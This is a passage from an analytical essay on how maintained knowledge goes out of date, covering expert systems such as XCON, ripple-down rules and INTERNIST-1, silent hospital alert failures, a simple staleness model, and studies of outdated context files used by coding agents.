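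Weitz argues that the owner of an expert system must understand the program's structure as well as its subject, because someone has to test how each new entry affects the old ones. If outside consultants built the system, the company must either keep paying them or train its own staff. Weitz based this advice on published cases and a project at Digital to help technicians repair circuit boards. The advice is sensible, but Weitz did not compare systems with a permanent owner to systems without one.

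The machine example also shows why it is hard to separate the loss of an owner from outdated rules. Suppose the engineer who maintains the program leaves, and nobody updates it when a new machine model arrives. The program gives bad advice, and the technicians stop using it. A manager asked about this years later could truthfully say that the developer left or that the users lost interest. Gill's survey would then count the case as managerial, although outdated rules contributed.

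Now suppose the company stops servicing the machine. It moves the engineer to other work, the technicians no longer need the program, and its rules then go out of date. Anyone who inspected the rule base later might conclude that the outdated rules had led people to abandon the system, when the rules went out of date because nobody was using it.

The popular account requires that the engineer stays and tries to keep up but the knowledge changes too fast. Gill's findings count most heavily against this as the usual cause. XCON came close to this situation, but Digital kept it running for years by paying for a large team.

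Telling these cases apart would require dated records of each system's corrections, errors and use. Interviews are a weak substitute, because people may remember only the last thing that went wrong, and developers may blame managers or users rather than their own program. On the other side, Nurminen and colleagues cite a 1996 case study by Millett and Powell in which insufficient resources for maintenance were among the main causes of failure, along with poor project control and financial constraints. But that study covered a single company, and managers decide what resources maintenance gets.

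If expert systems were more often abandoned through neglect, then the text that retrieval-grounded agents rely on should become outdated sooner when nobody is responsible for it than when it has an owner, even if both kinds of text describe things that change equally fast.

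## Rule bases that stayed in use for years

About a third of the expert systems in Gill's survey were still thriving in 1992, and some rule bases elsewhere lasted much longer. Several of the best-documented ones are medical, and their developers' accounts of how they kept the knowledge correct suggest which designs made upkeep manageable. Hospital records show that a medically correct rule can stop working without anyone noticing for years.

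### Garvan-ES1

Garvan-ES1, from the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, added comments to thyroid test results to help general practitioners interpret them. It was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, according to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009). It was maintained continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that the program produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. While in use, it grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. A small change to one rule could alter conclusions elsewhere, a problem similar to XCON's but on about a tenth of the scale. Its developers could add only about two rules a day.

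Compton and Jansen traced the problem to how experts explain their decisions. They argued that experts justify why a decision is correct, in terms that vary with the context, and never report how they reached it. A doctor might cite a hormone level to rule out one disease and the patient's history to rule out another. Each explanation is adequate in its context, but a conventional rule base applies it to every case. R1's experts had likewise needed a concrete mistake to prompt them.

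### Exceptions instead of edits

Compton and Jansen's solution, ripple-down rules, arranges the rules as a tree of exceptions. The top rule is a default that always applies, such as "no thyroid disorder". The program tests the exceptions to the default one by one. When it finds one whose conditions hold, it tests the exceptions to that rule in the same way. The last rule whose conditions held supplies the conclusion.

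Maintenance follows a fixed routine:

1. An expert reviewing a case disagrees with the program's conclusion and enters the correct one.
2. The program shows the expert the stored case behind the faulty rule, which is the case that originally led someone to write it.
3. The expert chooses one or more features that separate the new case from the stored one.
4. The program turns those features into the conditions of a new rule, adds it as an exception at the point where the mistake occurred, and stores the new case with it.

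In the purest versions of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule. Gaines and Compton explain that an edit would force the expert to consider more cases, both those under the old rule and those under the rule it is an exception to.

### Four thyroid cases

Gaines and Compton illustrate the method with real patients from the Garvan data. The four patients below all have low T3, a thyroid hormone, and low FTI, an estimate of how much thyroid hormone is available to the body. They differ in TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and in some of the notes on their records. The diagnoses have code numbers, and 0 means no thyroid disorder.

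| Case | TSH | "Sick" | "Hypothyroid" | Program's conclusion | Correct diagnosis | Conditions of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | normal | yes | no | 0 | 32 | T3 low, FTI low |
| 25 | high | no | no | 32 | 11 | TSH high |
| 41 | high | yes | no | 11 | 15 | sick |
| 79 | missing | yes | yes | 32 | 14 | TSH missing, hypothyroid, sick |

In case 41, the low T3 and FTI lead to diagnosis 32, and the high TSH then triggers an exception that changes it to diagnosis 11. The expert says the diagnosis should be 15. Case 25, the stored case behind the faulty rule, differs from case 41 in several ways, and the expert chooses one of these differences, "sick", as the condition for a new rule. The new rule becomes an exception to the rule about high TSH.

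The production rule "if the patient is sick, conclude 15" would be useless on its own because it would also match cases 2 and 79. In the tree, it does no harm. Case 2 has normal TSH, so the program never reaches the new rule and the diagnosis stays 32. Case 25 reaches it, but that patient isn't sick, so the diagnosis stays 11.

In case 79, TSH is missing, so the rule about high TSH fails and the program falls back on 32. The relevant stored case is now case 2. The expert adds a second exception beside the one about high TSH. Case 2 doesn't meet the new exception's conditions because its TSH is known.

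The general principle is simple. Let $E_r$ be the set of cases that get their conclusion from rule $r$, and let $c$ be the condition of a new exception to it. Adding the exception can change the conclusion only for cases in

$$\{x \in E_r : c(x)\}.$$

The expert chooses $c$ so that it is false for the stored cases in $E_r$, so their answers stay the same. To make the change safely, the expert has to consider only one rule and the cases under it, whereas an XCON maintainer might have had to check every rule that used the same record in working memory.

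This protection can miss errors if the program stores only the cases that led to new rules. Suppose an earlier patient was sick, had the same hormone results as case 41 and correctly received diagnosis 11. The program did not store that case because the report needed no correction. An identical patient would now get diagnosis 15, and the comparison with case 25 would not reveal the mistake.

A later version of the method lets a case have several conclusions, so the same mistake can come from more than one rule. In Richards's example, one rule identifies frogs by their croaking and another by their diet of flies. A toad that croaks and eats flies matches both, so both rules need an exception. Richards reports that experts usually needed only two or three corrections, and commercial versions can copy the first correction to the other rules automatically.

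### From one hospital to 800 knowledge bases

Compton and Jansen rebuilt Garvan-ES1 with about 550 simpler rules, adding about ten an hour. Comparing this rate with two rules a day somewhat favors the new method, because the two researchers could work through past cases whose diagnoses were already known.

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which commented on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book about the method, gives its history. A trainee pathologist wrote about 200 rules before PEIRS went into service and about 1,800 more while it was running, more than one a day. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued daily, and a pathologist checked each comment.

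PEIRS ended because the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send cases to it and receive comments back. A survey like Gill's would have counted it as abandoned after four years, although its rules were apparently in good order.

Members of the PEIRS group and others then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method mainly to medical laboratories. Richards reported in 2009 that its customers had built about 100 knowledge bases in 14 laboratories. The appendix gives much larger figures of more than 800 knowledge bases, over 90 sites and 28 million patient reports a year. The largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules, more than twice as many as XCON had in 1987. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training.

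The appendix also describes one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 100 hours, or about two minutes per rule, which matches the company's median of a minute or two. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, by Compton, Peters and colleagues, likewise reports from the company's activity logs that experts kept adding rules for years and could do so quickly whatever the size or age of the knowledge base.

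These figures come from people with a stake in the method. Paul Compton helped to invent it, is the source of the figures for the 3,000-rule system, and owns a small share of the company. The logs are still better evidence than recollections, and a large exaggeration seems unlikely given how many rules pathologists have added. But the hours cover only writing rules. They leave out the time pathologists spend reading the report, spotting the mistake and noticing the feature that matters, which is part of their ordinary job. They also leave out connecting the program to a laboratory's computer system, which the appendix calls a major issue in every installation.

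Success also depended on people who knew the method. In every industrial use listed in the appendix except YAWL, a program for managing workflows, the main promoter had worked with ripple-down rules before. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found a similar dependence on a local manager in British companies.

### Changes that affect many rules

Ripple-down rules suit classification, where each case gets one or more labels and an expert can recognize a wrong one. They depend on that expert seeing the mistakes. In PEIRS a pathologist checked every comment, but Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers now issue over 80% of their patient-specific reports without human validation. These laboratories decide how much checking each kind of report needs, and presumably check less where the rules have been accurate. If the right answer for a familiar kind of case later changes, a laboratory could keep issuing the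 old answer for some time.

Warnings about unusual cases would help only partly. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an attempt to make a program ask for help when a case is beyond its competence. Such a program could flag a patient with a new combination of results, but it would be much less likely to flag an ordinary patient for whom doctors have changed their recommendation, because the case would not look unusual.

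The method handles some changes in the facts well. When the shop in the earlier example cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 on 1 March, it would have needed only one exception, which would refuse a refund if the customer bought the item on or after 1 March and more than 14 days ago. Earlier purchases would correctly keep the old terms.

A change that affects many rules is harder. Suppose doctors redefine a diagnosis that appears in 40 places in the tree. The expert can add exceptions as mistakes turn up, but patients get wrong comments until then. Richards describes another option, an unconditional "stop" rule that cancels an old rule's conclusion, but the cases the old rule covered then need new conclusions. The stored cases, which normally prevent mistakes, would also contain outdated answers, so the program would treat a correct change to one of them as a mistake.

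Gaines and Compton's study of Garvan's records gives an idea of how often such upheavals occur. They sorted 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990 by date and divided them into eight equal blocks. They used an algorithm to write ripple-down rules from each block, then tested those rules, without updating them, on the other blocks.

| Source of the rules | Errors on the next block | Errors on the last block |
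|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.34% | 12.27% |
| Block 2 | 5.72% | 11.72% |
| Block 3 | 8.15% | 11.80% |
| Block 4 | 6.26% | 6.70% |
| Block 5 | 3.85% | 3.86% |
| Block 6 | 3.86% | 3.39% |

Rules from the first three blocks were wrong for about 12% of the final patients, whereas rules from the fifth block were as accurate on the last block as on the sixth. Accuracy fell mostly in the middle of the period, not steadily as the rules aged. Gaines and Compton link the largest disruption, in 1984, to changes in hospital procedures when work on the expert system began. In a second test, they repeatedly rebuilt the rules from all the cases so far and tried them on the next 500. The error rate rose in 1984, then fell to less than 2% by the end of the decade.

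An algorithm built these rules from scratch each time, so the test measures how much the cases changed rather than how well an expert would have kept up by adding exceptions. But if other subjects change as unevenly, a few years with little change are a poor guide to how much maintenance a knowledge base will need.

### INTERNIST-1 and its disease profiles

INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for general internal medicine, kept its knowledge maintainable in another way. Work on it began at the University of Pittsburgh in 1971. Miller, who joined as a medical student and later helped lead the project, describes it in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010).

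The knowledge base consists of disease profiles instead of if-then rules. A profile lists an average of 85 findings that doctors have reported in patients with the disease. Each finding has one number for how strongly it suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice has a 1 for how strongly it suggests the disease, meaning that alcoholic hepatitis is an unusual cause of jaundice, and a 3 for frequency, meaning that about half of patients have it. A doctor can check an entry against medical journals without knowing how the program will use it.

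The team included a finding only if two separate groups had reliably reported it in their own patients. Jack Myers, the senior physician on the project, refused to adjust the entries just to improve the program's results on test cases. When the program misdiagnosed a case with a confirmed diagnosis, Myers usually looked for a gap in the profiles and changed them only if published evidence filled it.

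Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by about 1–3% a year. If a fraction $r$ of entries changes each year, and the changes fall on entries at random, half of the original entries remain unchanged after

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-r)}$$

years. This gives 69 years at 1% and 23 years at 3%. At the rate of 50% a year that Digital's team reported for XCON, it gives one year. (XCON's figure includes improvements as well as corrections, so the comparison is rough.) Miller writes that a knowledge base of the best treatments would have needed far more effort, because drugs and recommended therapies have a half-life of only a few years. The lesson Miller draws is to choose a subject that changes slowly enough for the team to keep up.

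Even at this slow pace, maintenance was an almost daily task. The team analyzed about 2,000 test cases in the first two decades and stored them for later use. Every two or three years it reran the textbook cases to check that later edits had not made the program worse. It also redid its literature review for each disease every five to ten years, or sooner if major new information appeared. When Legionnaires' disease was new, in 1976 and 1977, there were only reports of individual cases. Larger studies followed, and in 1980 Myers reviewed the whole profile from scratch.

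By Miller's account, building and maintaining the knowledge base has taken about 50 person-years. Each new profile took two to four weeks of full-time work, much of it done by volunteers. The amount of work also limited the design. In the mid-1980s the computer scientist Harry Pople wanted to add information about how severe a disease was and how it developed over time. Myers, who had already spent ten years on the profiles, replied that he did not have another hundred years of work left in him.

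Miller and Myers instead kept the profiles unchanged and wrote a new program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), to use them. An INTERNIST-1 consultation took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes, but QMR ran on a personal computer and could answer smaller questions in seconds or minutes. The knowledge could outlast the first program because the team had kept it separate from the method of diagnosis. MYCIN's rules, by contrast, mixed medical facts with instructions about what to do next.

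Myers had a photographic memory and spent 20 hours a week in the library, so others might have been unable to take over the project. Nunzia Giuse, another member of the team, tested this by giving clinicians at seven sites the same 109 articles and a program for entering findings. They produced very similar profiles of perinephric abscess, an infection next to the kidney. This suggests that a clear procedure can make a knowledge base less dependent on one expert, though the test covered only one disease and the clinicians didn't have to find the articles themselves.

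### Hospital alerts that stopped unnoticed

Rules are also common in today's hospitals. Many patient record systems include clinical decision support, which reminds doctors to order a test, for example, or warns them that two drugs interact. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. (Adam Wright, the lead author, is not the Wright who worked on AT&T's PROSE.)

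One rule suggested a thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. It applied to patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts still appeared. Patients who started the drug later got no alerts. The failure had no visible effect at first because their alerts would not have been due until they had taken the drug for a year. The number of alerts then declined slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

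Wright discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. The hospital fixed it the next day. Wright and colleagues estimate from the normal pattern of alerts that 9,774 were missing, about 29% of the expected number. The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

The rule's medical advice was as sound in 2013 as in 2009. Only its link to the drug list was out of date, so a doctor reviewing the medical content would have found nothing to correct.

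Wright and colleagues then plotted the activity of all 201 active alerts and found a second silent failure. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days, and an estimated 176,708 alerts were missing. The cause was a faulty edit rather than stale content. Someone had added conditions for sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, without specifying any values, so the rule could never apply. The manual change log had no record of the edit, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to find it.

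Users noticed quickly when the hospital's system produced too many alerts, but they had no similar reason to complain about an alert that did not appear. After a software upgrade, the system recommended mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy, and many users reported the problem immediately. In the fourth case, a faulty drug classification service made the system recommend drugs such as aspirin to heart patients who were already taking them. Users soon complained, although the problem took 19 days to fix.

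Other hospitals have had similar trouble. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Eighteen had seen failures connected with changes to codes or data fields, and 24 had learned of problems from users. The sample was small and not representative, and officers with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports the same patterns across organizations and record systems, including failures after updates to codes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, involving the lists that specify how patients take a drug. Some of these malfunctions produced false alerts, and others suppressed necessary ones.

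The Boston hospital had a team responsible for its rules, with advanced tools for managing them. Even so, in the amiodarone case, the team took more than three years to find out that someone else had changed a system the rules referred to. To keep written knowledge working, its owner therefore also has to learn of such changes.

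## Why written knowledge goes out of date, and what that predicts

Three things went wrong with the Boston hospital's amiodarone alert: the drug's code changed, the rule depended on the old code, and nobody noticed the missing alerts for more than three years. Gill's survey identifies a fourth problem, the loss of the people who maintained a system. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies, and some apply more closely to language models than others do.

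### Four causes

| Cause | Rules | Retrieved documents | Context files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world changes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly through changes to the code |
| Entries depend on one another | Yes, both in what they state and in how they run | Yes, but only in what they state | Yes, but only in what they state |
| The owner leaves | Yes, and a successor needs long training | Yes, but a successor can start editing at once | Yes, and it may be unclear who the owner was |
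| Errors go unnoticed | Yes, especially when a rule stops applying | Yes, especially when old and new versions are both available | Yes, because a program can check few of the lines |

Entries become false when the world changes, whatever form they take. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) give unusually detailed counts of such changes from British Coal, where clerks handled employees' claims for work-related injuries. In a typical year the clerks had to take account of 10 to 20 court judgments in British Coal cases, 5 more involving other employers, up to 20 new statutory instruments (a form of secondary legislation), 10 technical instructions and 10 to 15 changes in company policy. The company expected another 30 changes from other sources, such as new medical opinion on which substances cause dermatitis. That adds up to as many as 100 changes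 a year, or about two a week.

Bench-Capon and Coenen thought such changes were the greatest barrier to the routine use of expert systems in law, because a company would not pay for a program without knowing how long it would last. They were developing maintenance tools, so they had a reason to stress the problem. But if they were right, Gill's survey misses part of the damage, since it couldn't count systems nobody built.

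A context file mostly describes the code in its repository, which coding agents can change very quickly. Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, describes an extreme case in a 2026 post titled *Harness Engineering* (unrelated to the study of eleven coding agents with the same title). Agents wrote all of a product's code, and a team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 sets of changes in five months. The team first tried putting all its guidance in one big AGENTS.md file, which turned into "a graveyard of stale rules".

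Frequent maintenance doesn't prove that the world is changing, however. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites an expert system that always needed one more important addition or correction, and warns that this can happen even when the subject is stable.

Entries can depend on one another in two ways. Rules can interfere with one another as they run, as they did in XCON and the Hubble system. This problem largely disappears with text, because sentences on a help page don't trigger one another. But one entry may also be true only because another is, and that applies to text as much as to rules.

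Bench-Capon and Coenen illustrate this with a British pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. Another section of the law set that age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert would probably combine the two sections into one convenient rule, which grants the pension to men born before 5 July 1883 and women born before 5 July 1888. If Parliament then changed the pensionable age, nothing in the rule would show that it was affected. Bench-Capon and Coenen therefore recommend keeping the two sections as separate entries and recording the source of each. A help page that states only the birth dates has the same weakness.

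When a knowledge base loses its owner, its entries stop being corrected, though the loss itself makes none of them false. This affects rule bases most, because a successor has to learn how the program works, which took Digital's group about a year with XCON. Text is easier to correct, since anyone who knows a shop's refund policy can fix a sentence about it. But text that many people can edit may have nobody who feels responsible for it. Lopopolo writes that people in the OpenAI project stopped maintaining the big instruction file, and that its format made it hard to check whether the contents were current and who owned them.

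Errors in retrieved text are easy to miss partly because they are irregular. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, small differences in similarity decided whether a search returned the old or the new version of a fact, and it returned the old one 53% of the time. Errors from a context file are more predictable, since the agent loads the same stale line in every session. But reviewers see the resulting code or email, and may not trace a mistake in it back to the file.

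### A simple model of staleness

A little arithmetic shows how these causes combine. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real system.

Suppose correct entries go stale at a rate $a$ per year and maintainers repair stale ones at a rate $b$, so that a stale entry waits $1/b$ years on average. If $s$ is the stale share, then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = a(1-s) - bs.$$

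In the long run, as many entries go stale as maintainers repair, and the stale share settles at

$$s = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

An answer that needs five entries has a chance of $1-(1-s)^5$ of meeting at least one stale entry. With $a = 0.5$, the results are:

| Average wait for repair | Long-run stale share | Chance of a stale entry among five |
|---|---|---|
| One month ($b = 12$) | 4% | 18% |
| One year ($b = 1$) | 33% | 87% |

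If nobody repairs anything, the stale share after $t$ years is $1 - e^{-at}$, which is 39% after one year and 63% after two.

In the long run, only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters. A subject that changes quickly can therefore have fresher documentation than one that changes slowly, if someone repairs its entries fast enough. *ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use changing company data, supports the emphasis on repair because it attributes staleness to the schedule for refreshing stored copies rather than to their age. A changing world raises $a$, while a missing owner or an unnoticed error lowers $b$. Dependence between entries does both, because one change can make several entries stale, some of which are hard to find.

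The formula has a precedent in research on search engines. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, studied how a program should revisit web pages to keep its copies current. If it picks pages at random, the stale share is the one above, with $b$ as the rate of visits. Visiting every page in a fixed order works better. With $r = a/b$, the average stale share is then

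$$1 - \frac{1-e^{-r}}{r}.$$

For $a = 0.5$, reviewing every entry exactly once a year leaves 21% stale on average, compared with 33% for random checks at the same average rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina also found that visiting fast-changing pages more often isn't always best, because if a page changes again an hour after a visit, the stored copy is current for only that hour.

The model assumes that entries change at random, independently and at the same average rate, and that every repair is correct. It ignores entries that are missing or were never correct. Real changes often come in bursts, as they did in the Garvan hospital's records around 1984, and dependent entries can go stale together. The 18% figure assumes that the five entries are independent. If all five came from one page that someone either maintains or neglects as a whole, the chance would be closer to 4%.

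The prediction also depends on assuming a single rate. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) sorts questions into classes, from historical facts that don't change to live prices that change within hours, and gives each class its own half-life. Suppose half of a shop's entries never change and the other half go stale at a rate of 1 a year. The average rate is still 0.5, but after two years without repair 43% of the entries are stale, compared with the 63% that a single rate of 0.5 predicts. Customers may still run into stale entries more than 43% of the time if they ask mostly about the half that changes.

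The choice of $a = 0.5$ comes from XCON, where about half the rules changed each year. But that figure covers all maintenance work, not just updates to outdated rules, so XCON's correct rules presumably went out of date more slowly.

### Recording why an entry is there

Before expert systems became a big business, AI researchers had proposed a way to update beliefs when the premises they depend on are withdrawn. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the justifications for each belief. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. When someone withdraws a premise, the program finds the beliefs that relied on it and marks them "out" unless another justification still holds.

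Suppose that when the shop still allowed refunds for 30 days, someone added this line to its context file: "Send the refund reminder on day 25." The line depends on the refund period without mentioning it. When the period falls to 14 days, a search for "30 days" finds the old help page but misses the reminder. A truth maintenance system would have linked the reminder to the refund period, so withdrawing the 30-day period would also have withdrawn the reminder. Someone would still have to record the change and choose a new day for the reminder.

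Ordinary documents have no such links. One page may link to another, but the link doesn't record that a particular sentence is true only if another one is. Several recent projects try to add these links to agents' notes. *PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for notes in ordinary language. Unlike Doyle's, it relies on a language model to infer how new evidence bears on an old note, and it ranks notes in a search partly by how valid they are. It also keeps outdated notes, because they are still useful for answering questions about the past.

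Inferring the links is the weak point. *TRACE* (2026), a similar project, gives the example of an agent that has recommended something for a trip. A later conversation about trains doesn't affect the itinerary, but a new destination may make the recommendation useless. TRACE uses a model to propose such conflicts and check each one against the original observations, but it may miss some.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) record the links earlier, when the agent reaches a conclusion, because its reasons are available then. In one of their simulated histories, an agent checks a software library and notes that it passed. The library uses a model signed with a security key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user passes on a notice that the key is no longer valid. The notice mentions only the key, so a search for notes about the library doesn't find it. The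 agent's original note was true when written, and no later note contradicts it.

Without links, agents in this test published 62% of the items whose support had failed in this way, compared with 0.3% with links. But the low figure depends on capturing the links. When the simulated users mentioned what an item depended on in a different session from the check, the rate rose to between 9% and 22%. It would probably be higher in an ordinary company, where people seldom write down their reasons.

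### How agents differ from expert systems

Text needs no encoding, so a person who spots a mistake can often fix it in a minute, which raises $b$. But a program can search formal rules for certain faults, an advantage that text lacks. Bench-Capon and Coenen list redundant rules, missing links and contradictions. Suppose one rule says that a purchase 20 days old qualifies for a refund and another says that it doesn't. Together, the rules imply that no purchase is ever 20 days old. The maintainers know that such purchases exist, so a tool can flag the pair as what Bench-Capon and Coenen call a "soft inconsistency". Two help pages with the same conflict can stay online until a person or a model happens to compare them.

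An expert system had only its rules and the facts of the case, whereas a language model can also produce an answer without consulting any documents. If that answer conflicts with a document, the conflict is a sign that the document may be wrong. This protection is usually missing for private facts, such as the shop's refund period. Ahmed and colleagues also found that even very accurate models often gave up correct answers when they saw an outdated document, and that most models' answers without documents were noticeably worse on recent changes.

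Agents can also inspect the world, whereas XCON worked from written descriptions of components and couldn't look inside a cabinet. The agents in Lopopolo's project can start the application, operate it and search its logs, so they can test a claim such as "the service starts in under 800 milliseconds". But they can't learn from the logs whether the company still intends to honor a promise to its customers. Checking also takes time, and as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent that repeats every check gains little from having a memory.

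Finally, models might do the upkeep themselves. Lopopolo's team runs a "doc-gardening" agent that regularly looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections. If this works well, the loss of a human owner should matter much less than it did in the 1980s. But long before language models, Menzies described what he called the recursive maintenance problem, which is that knowledge about how to maintain a knowledge base must itself be maintained. A gardening agent's instructions can also go out of date, for example when the team changes which documents count as authoritative.

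### Four predictions

If the causes do carry over, the following should be true of retrieval-grounded agents and the text they use.

1. *Prevalence.* Where a subject keeps changing and nobody regularly corrects the text about it, a substantial share of the entries will be stale, and that share will grow with the time since the last repair. It would refute this prediction if old, neglected context files in busy repositories turned out to be about as accurate as new ones. Counting references to deleted code gives only a minimum, because a line can also be wrong about code that still exists.

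2. *Ownership.* Among texts whose subjects change equally fast, those with an owner who hears about the changes will contain fewer stale entries, and repairs will come sooner. The prediction fails if owned and unowned texts go stale to the same extent. A fair comparison has to match the texts for pace of change, since companies may be more likely to appoint owners for documents that need frequent updates.

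3. *Behavior under stale knowledge.* Agents will often act on stale text, even when their unaided answer was correct or the right evidence was within reach, though less uniformly than a rule engine would. This would be wrong if outdated text caused hardly more errors than matching up-to-date text, or if agents routinely checked a doubtful line before acting on it.

4. *Cost.* Over the years that a body of text is in use, keeping it correct will take more work than writing it did, as Polit suspected of expert systems. Records from several years of use would refute this if the text stayed accurate and upkeep, including the time people spent reviewing models' edits, still cost less than the original writing. Low spending on text that nobody keeps accurate wouldn't count. This prediction is the least secure, because easy editing and automated upkeep could both make maintenance far cheaper than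 it was for rules.

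## How outdated are the context files in software repositories

Context files are easier to test for staleness than most documents because a repository's history contains earlier versions of both the file and the code it describes. Researchers can check whether a line was true when it was written and, if it later became false, roughly when. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian did this for 3,346 open-source projects.

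They checked two kinds of statement. A path claim names a file or folder, such as a line saying that web requests are handled in `src/server/routes/`. A dependency rule limits which parts of a program may use which others, for example by forbidding the user interface from importing database code directly.

### Paths that no longer exist, or never did

A program collected 41,090 path claims from 3,602 context files and looked for each path in the project as of early 2026. It could not find 2,182 of the paths, or 5.3%.

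Many of these were not errors. The program picked up almost anything that looked like a path, including placeholders, examples, and folders that exist only after someone builds the software. Ghimire therefore went through a random sample of 180 missing paths by hand, counting a path as wrong only if the text presented it as an existing part of the repository. That was true of 76, or 42%. The estimated rate of real errors is the product of the two shares:

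$$5.3\% \times 0.42 \approx 2.2\%$$

With sampling error, the range is 1.9% to 2.6%. The program could also have erred in the other direction, because it accepted a path that matched only the end of a longer path. A check of 100 paths it had found turned up one mistake.

Ghimire and Damian repeated the check on READMEs, the files that introduce a project to human readers. The program could not find 12.2% of the paths in them, but only 29% of a sample of those were real errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 3.5%. In projects where both kinds of file contained paths, the rates were about 2.1% for context files and 3.3% for READMEs. The estimates for READMEs are less precise, and Ghimire and Damian treat the two kinds of file as similarly accurate.

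Ghimire and Damian estimate that 44% of the real errors in context files were claims that went stale, and 56% were wrong from the start. Of the 2,182 missing paths, 1,737 never existed while the claim was in the file, and the other 445 disappeared later. The estimate adjusts for the share of sampled paths that were real errors, which was 31% in the first group and nearly all in the second. Stale paths make up only about 1% of all path claims. Some of the claims that were never correct name folders from a planned layout that nobody built, or files that seem to be invented.

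### How quickly developers correct them

Of 44,732 claims that were correct at first, 1,151 (2.6%) became outdated during the observation period because their path disappeared. This is about one claim in 100 per month, or roughly 11% a year if the rate stays constant. The simple model of staleness used an assumed rate of 50% a year, based on XCON, so paths in context files seem to go out of date much more slowly.

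The yearly figure is uncertain because the median file was observed for only 67 days. Half of the paths with a known removal date disappeared within 20 days after the claim was added. Ghimire and Damian suggest that developers may still be reorganizing the code when they write the file, but slow changes also had little chance to appear in such a short period.

By the end, developers or their agents had corrected or removed 706 of the 1,151 outdated claims (61%). In 61% of these repairs, the context file changed in the same commit (a saved set of changes) as the code, so no saved version of the project contained the outdated line, and the developers had prevented an error rather than repaired one. The remaining claims, roughly 720, were outdated for some time. Of these, 445 (62%) were still there at the end, a median of 59 days after the path they referred to had disappeared.

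So developers who move a folder often update the context file at once, but if they forget, the mistake tends to stay. Developers fixed 73% of outdated claims in AGENTS.md files, compared with 59% in CLAUDE.md files and 43% in the instruction files for GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant.

### Rules that the code already broke

Dependency rules were harder to collect. A keyword search found 1,645 candidate sentences, and a language model sorted them and translated the real rules into a form a program could test. Only 357 were dependency rules, and about half of those were too vague to check. The rest contained 184 separate rules, and Ghimire reviewed all of them.

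The program reported that the code already broke 51 of these rules on the day they were written. Ghimire confirmed 33 of these violations (18% of all the rules), and a second reviewer agreed with 49 of the 51 verdicts. The other 18 were mostly false alarms in which the program had misread the rule or missed an exception. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed violations of 5 out of 40 rules that had passed the test.

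The program found only four rules that held at first and were broken at the end of the period. Developers and agents made 7,480 later commits to code that the rules covered, and Ghimire confirmed new violations in only 14 of them.

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. Some of these rules describe a team's goal. One project's file forbids imports from MUI, a library of interface components, and says the team is removing it. The code contained 132 such imports when the rule was written and 74 at the end. Another file bans a standard Go library from business code, which imported it 107 times at both dates.

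These rules never described the code correctly, though they may be exactly the instructions the team wants for new code. Either way, the 18% isn't evidence of decay. Counting it with the stale paths would repeat the confusion in R1's problem reports, where "incorrect" covered both outdated and miswritten rules.

### One percent of references, a quarter of repositories

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, report a figure that sounds far worse. They found outdated references to code in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Their method looks for names of functions, libraries, scripts and files, and works in four steps:

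1. Extract everything in the current context file that looks like a piece of code.
2. Search for each name in the source code as it was when someone first added the context file.
3. Search for the same names in the current source code.
4. Count a reference as stale if the name was there at first and is now gone.

They used DOCER, an existing tool for checking READMEs and wikis, without adapting it. Of 18,048 references that were valid at the start, 230 (1.27%) had gone stale, close to the rate of stale paths in Ghimire and Damian's data. The stale references were spread over 82 repositories, most of which had only one or two.

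A repository counts as affected if even one reference is stale, and the average repository in this sample had about 51. If each reference had the same independent chance $p$ of being stale, the share of repositories with at least one among $n$ references would be

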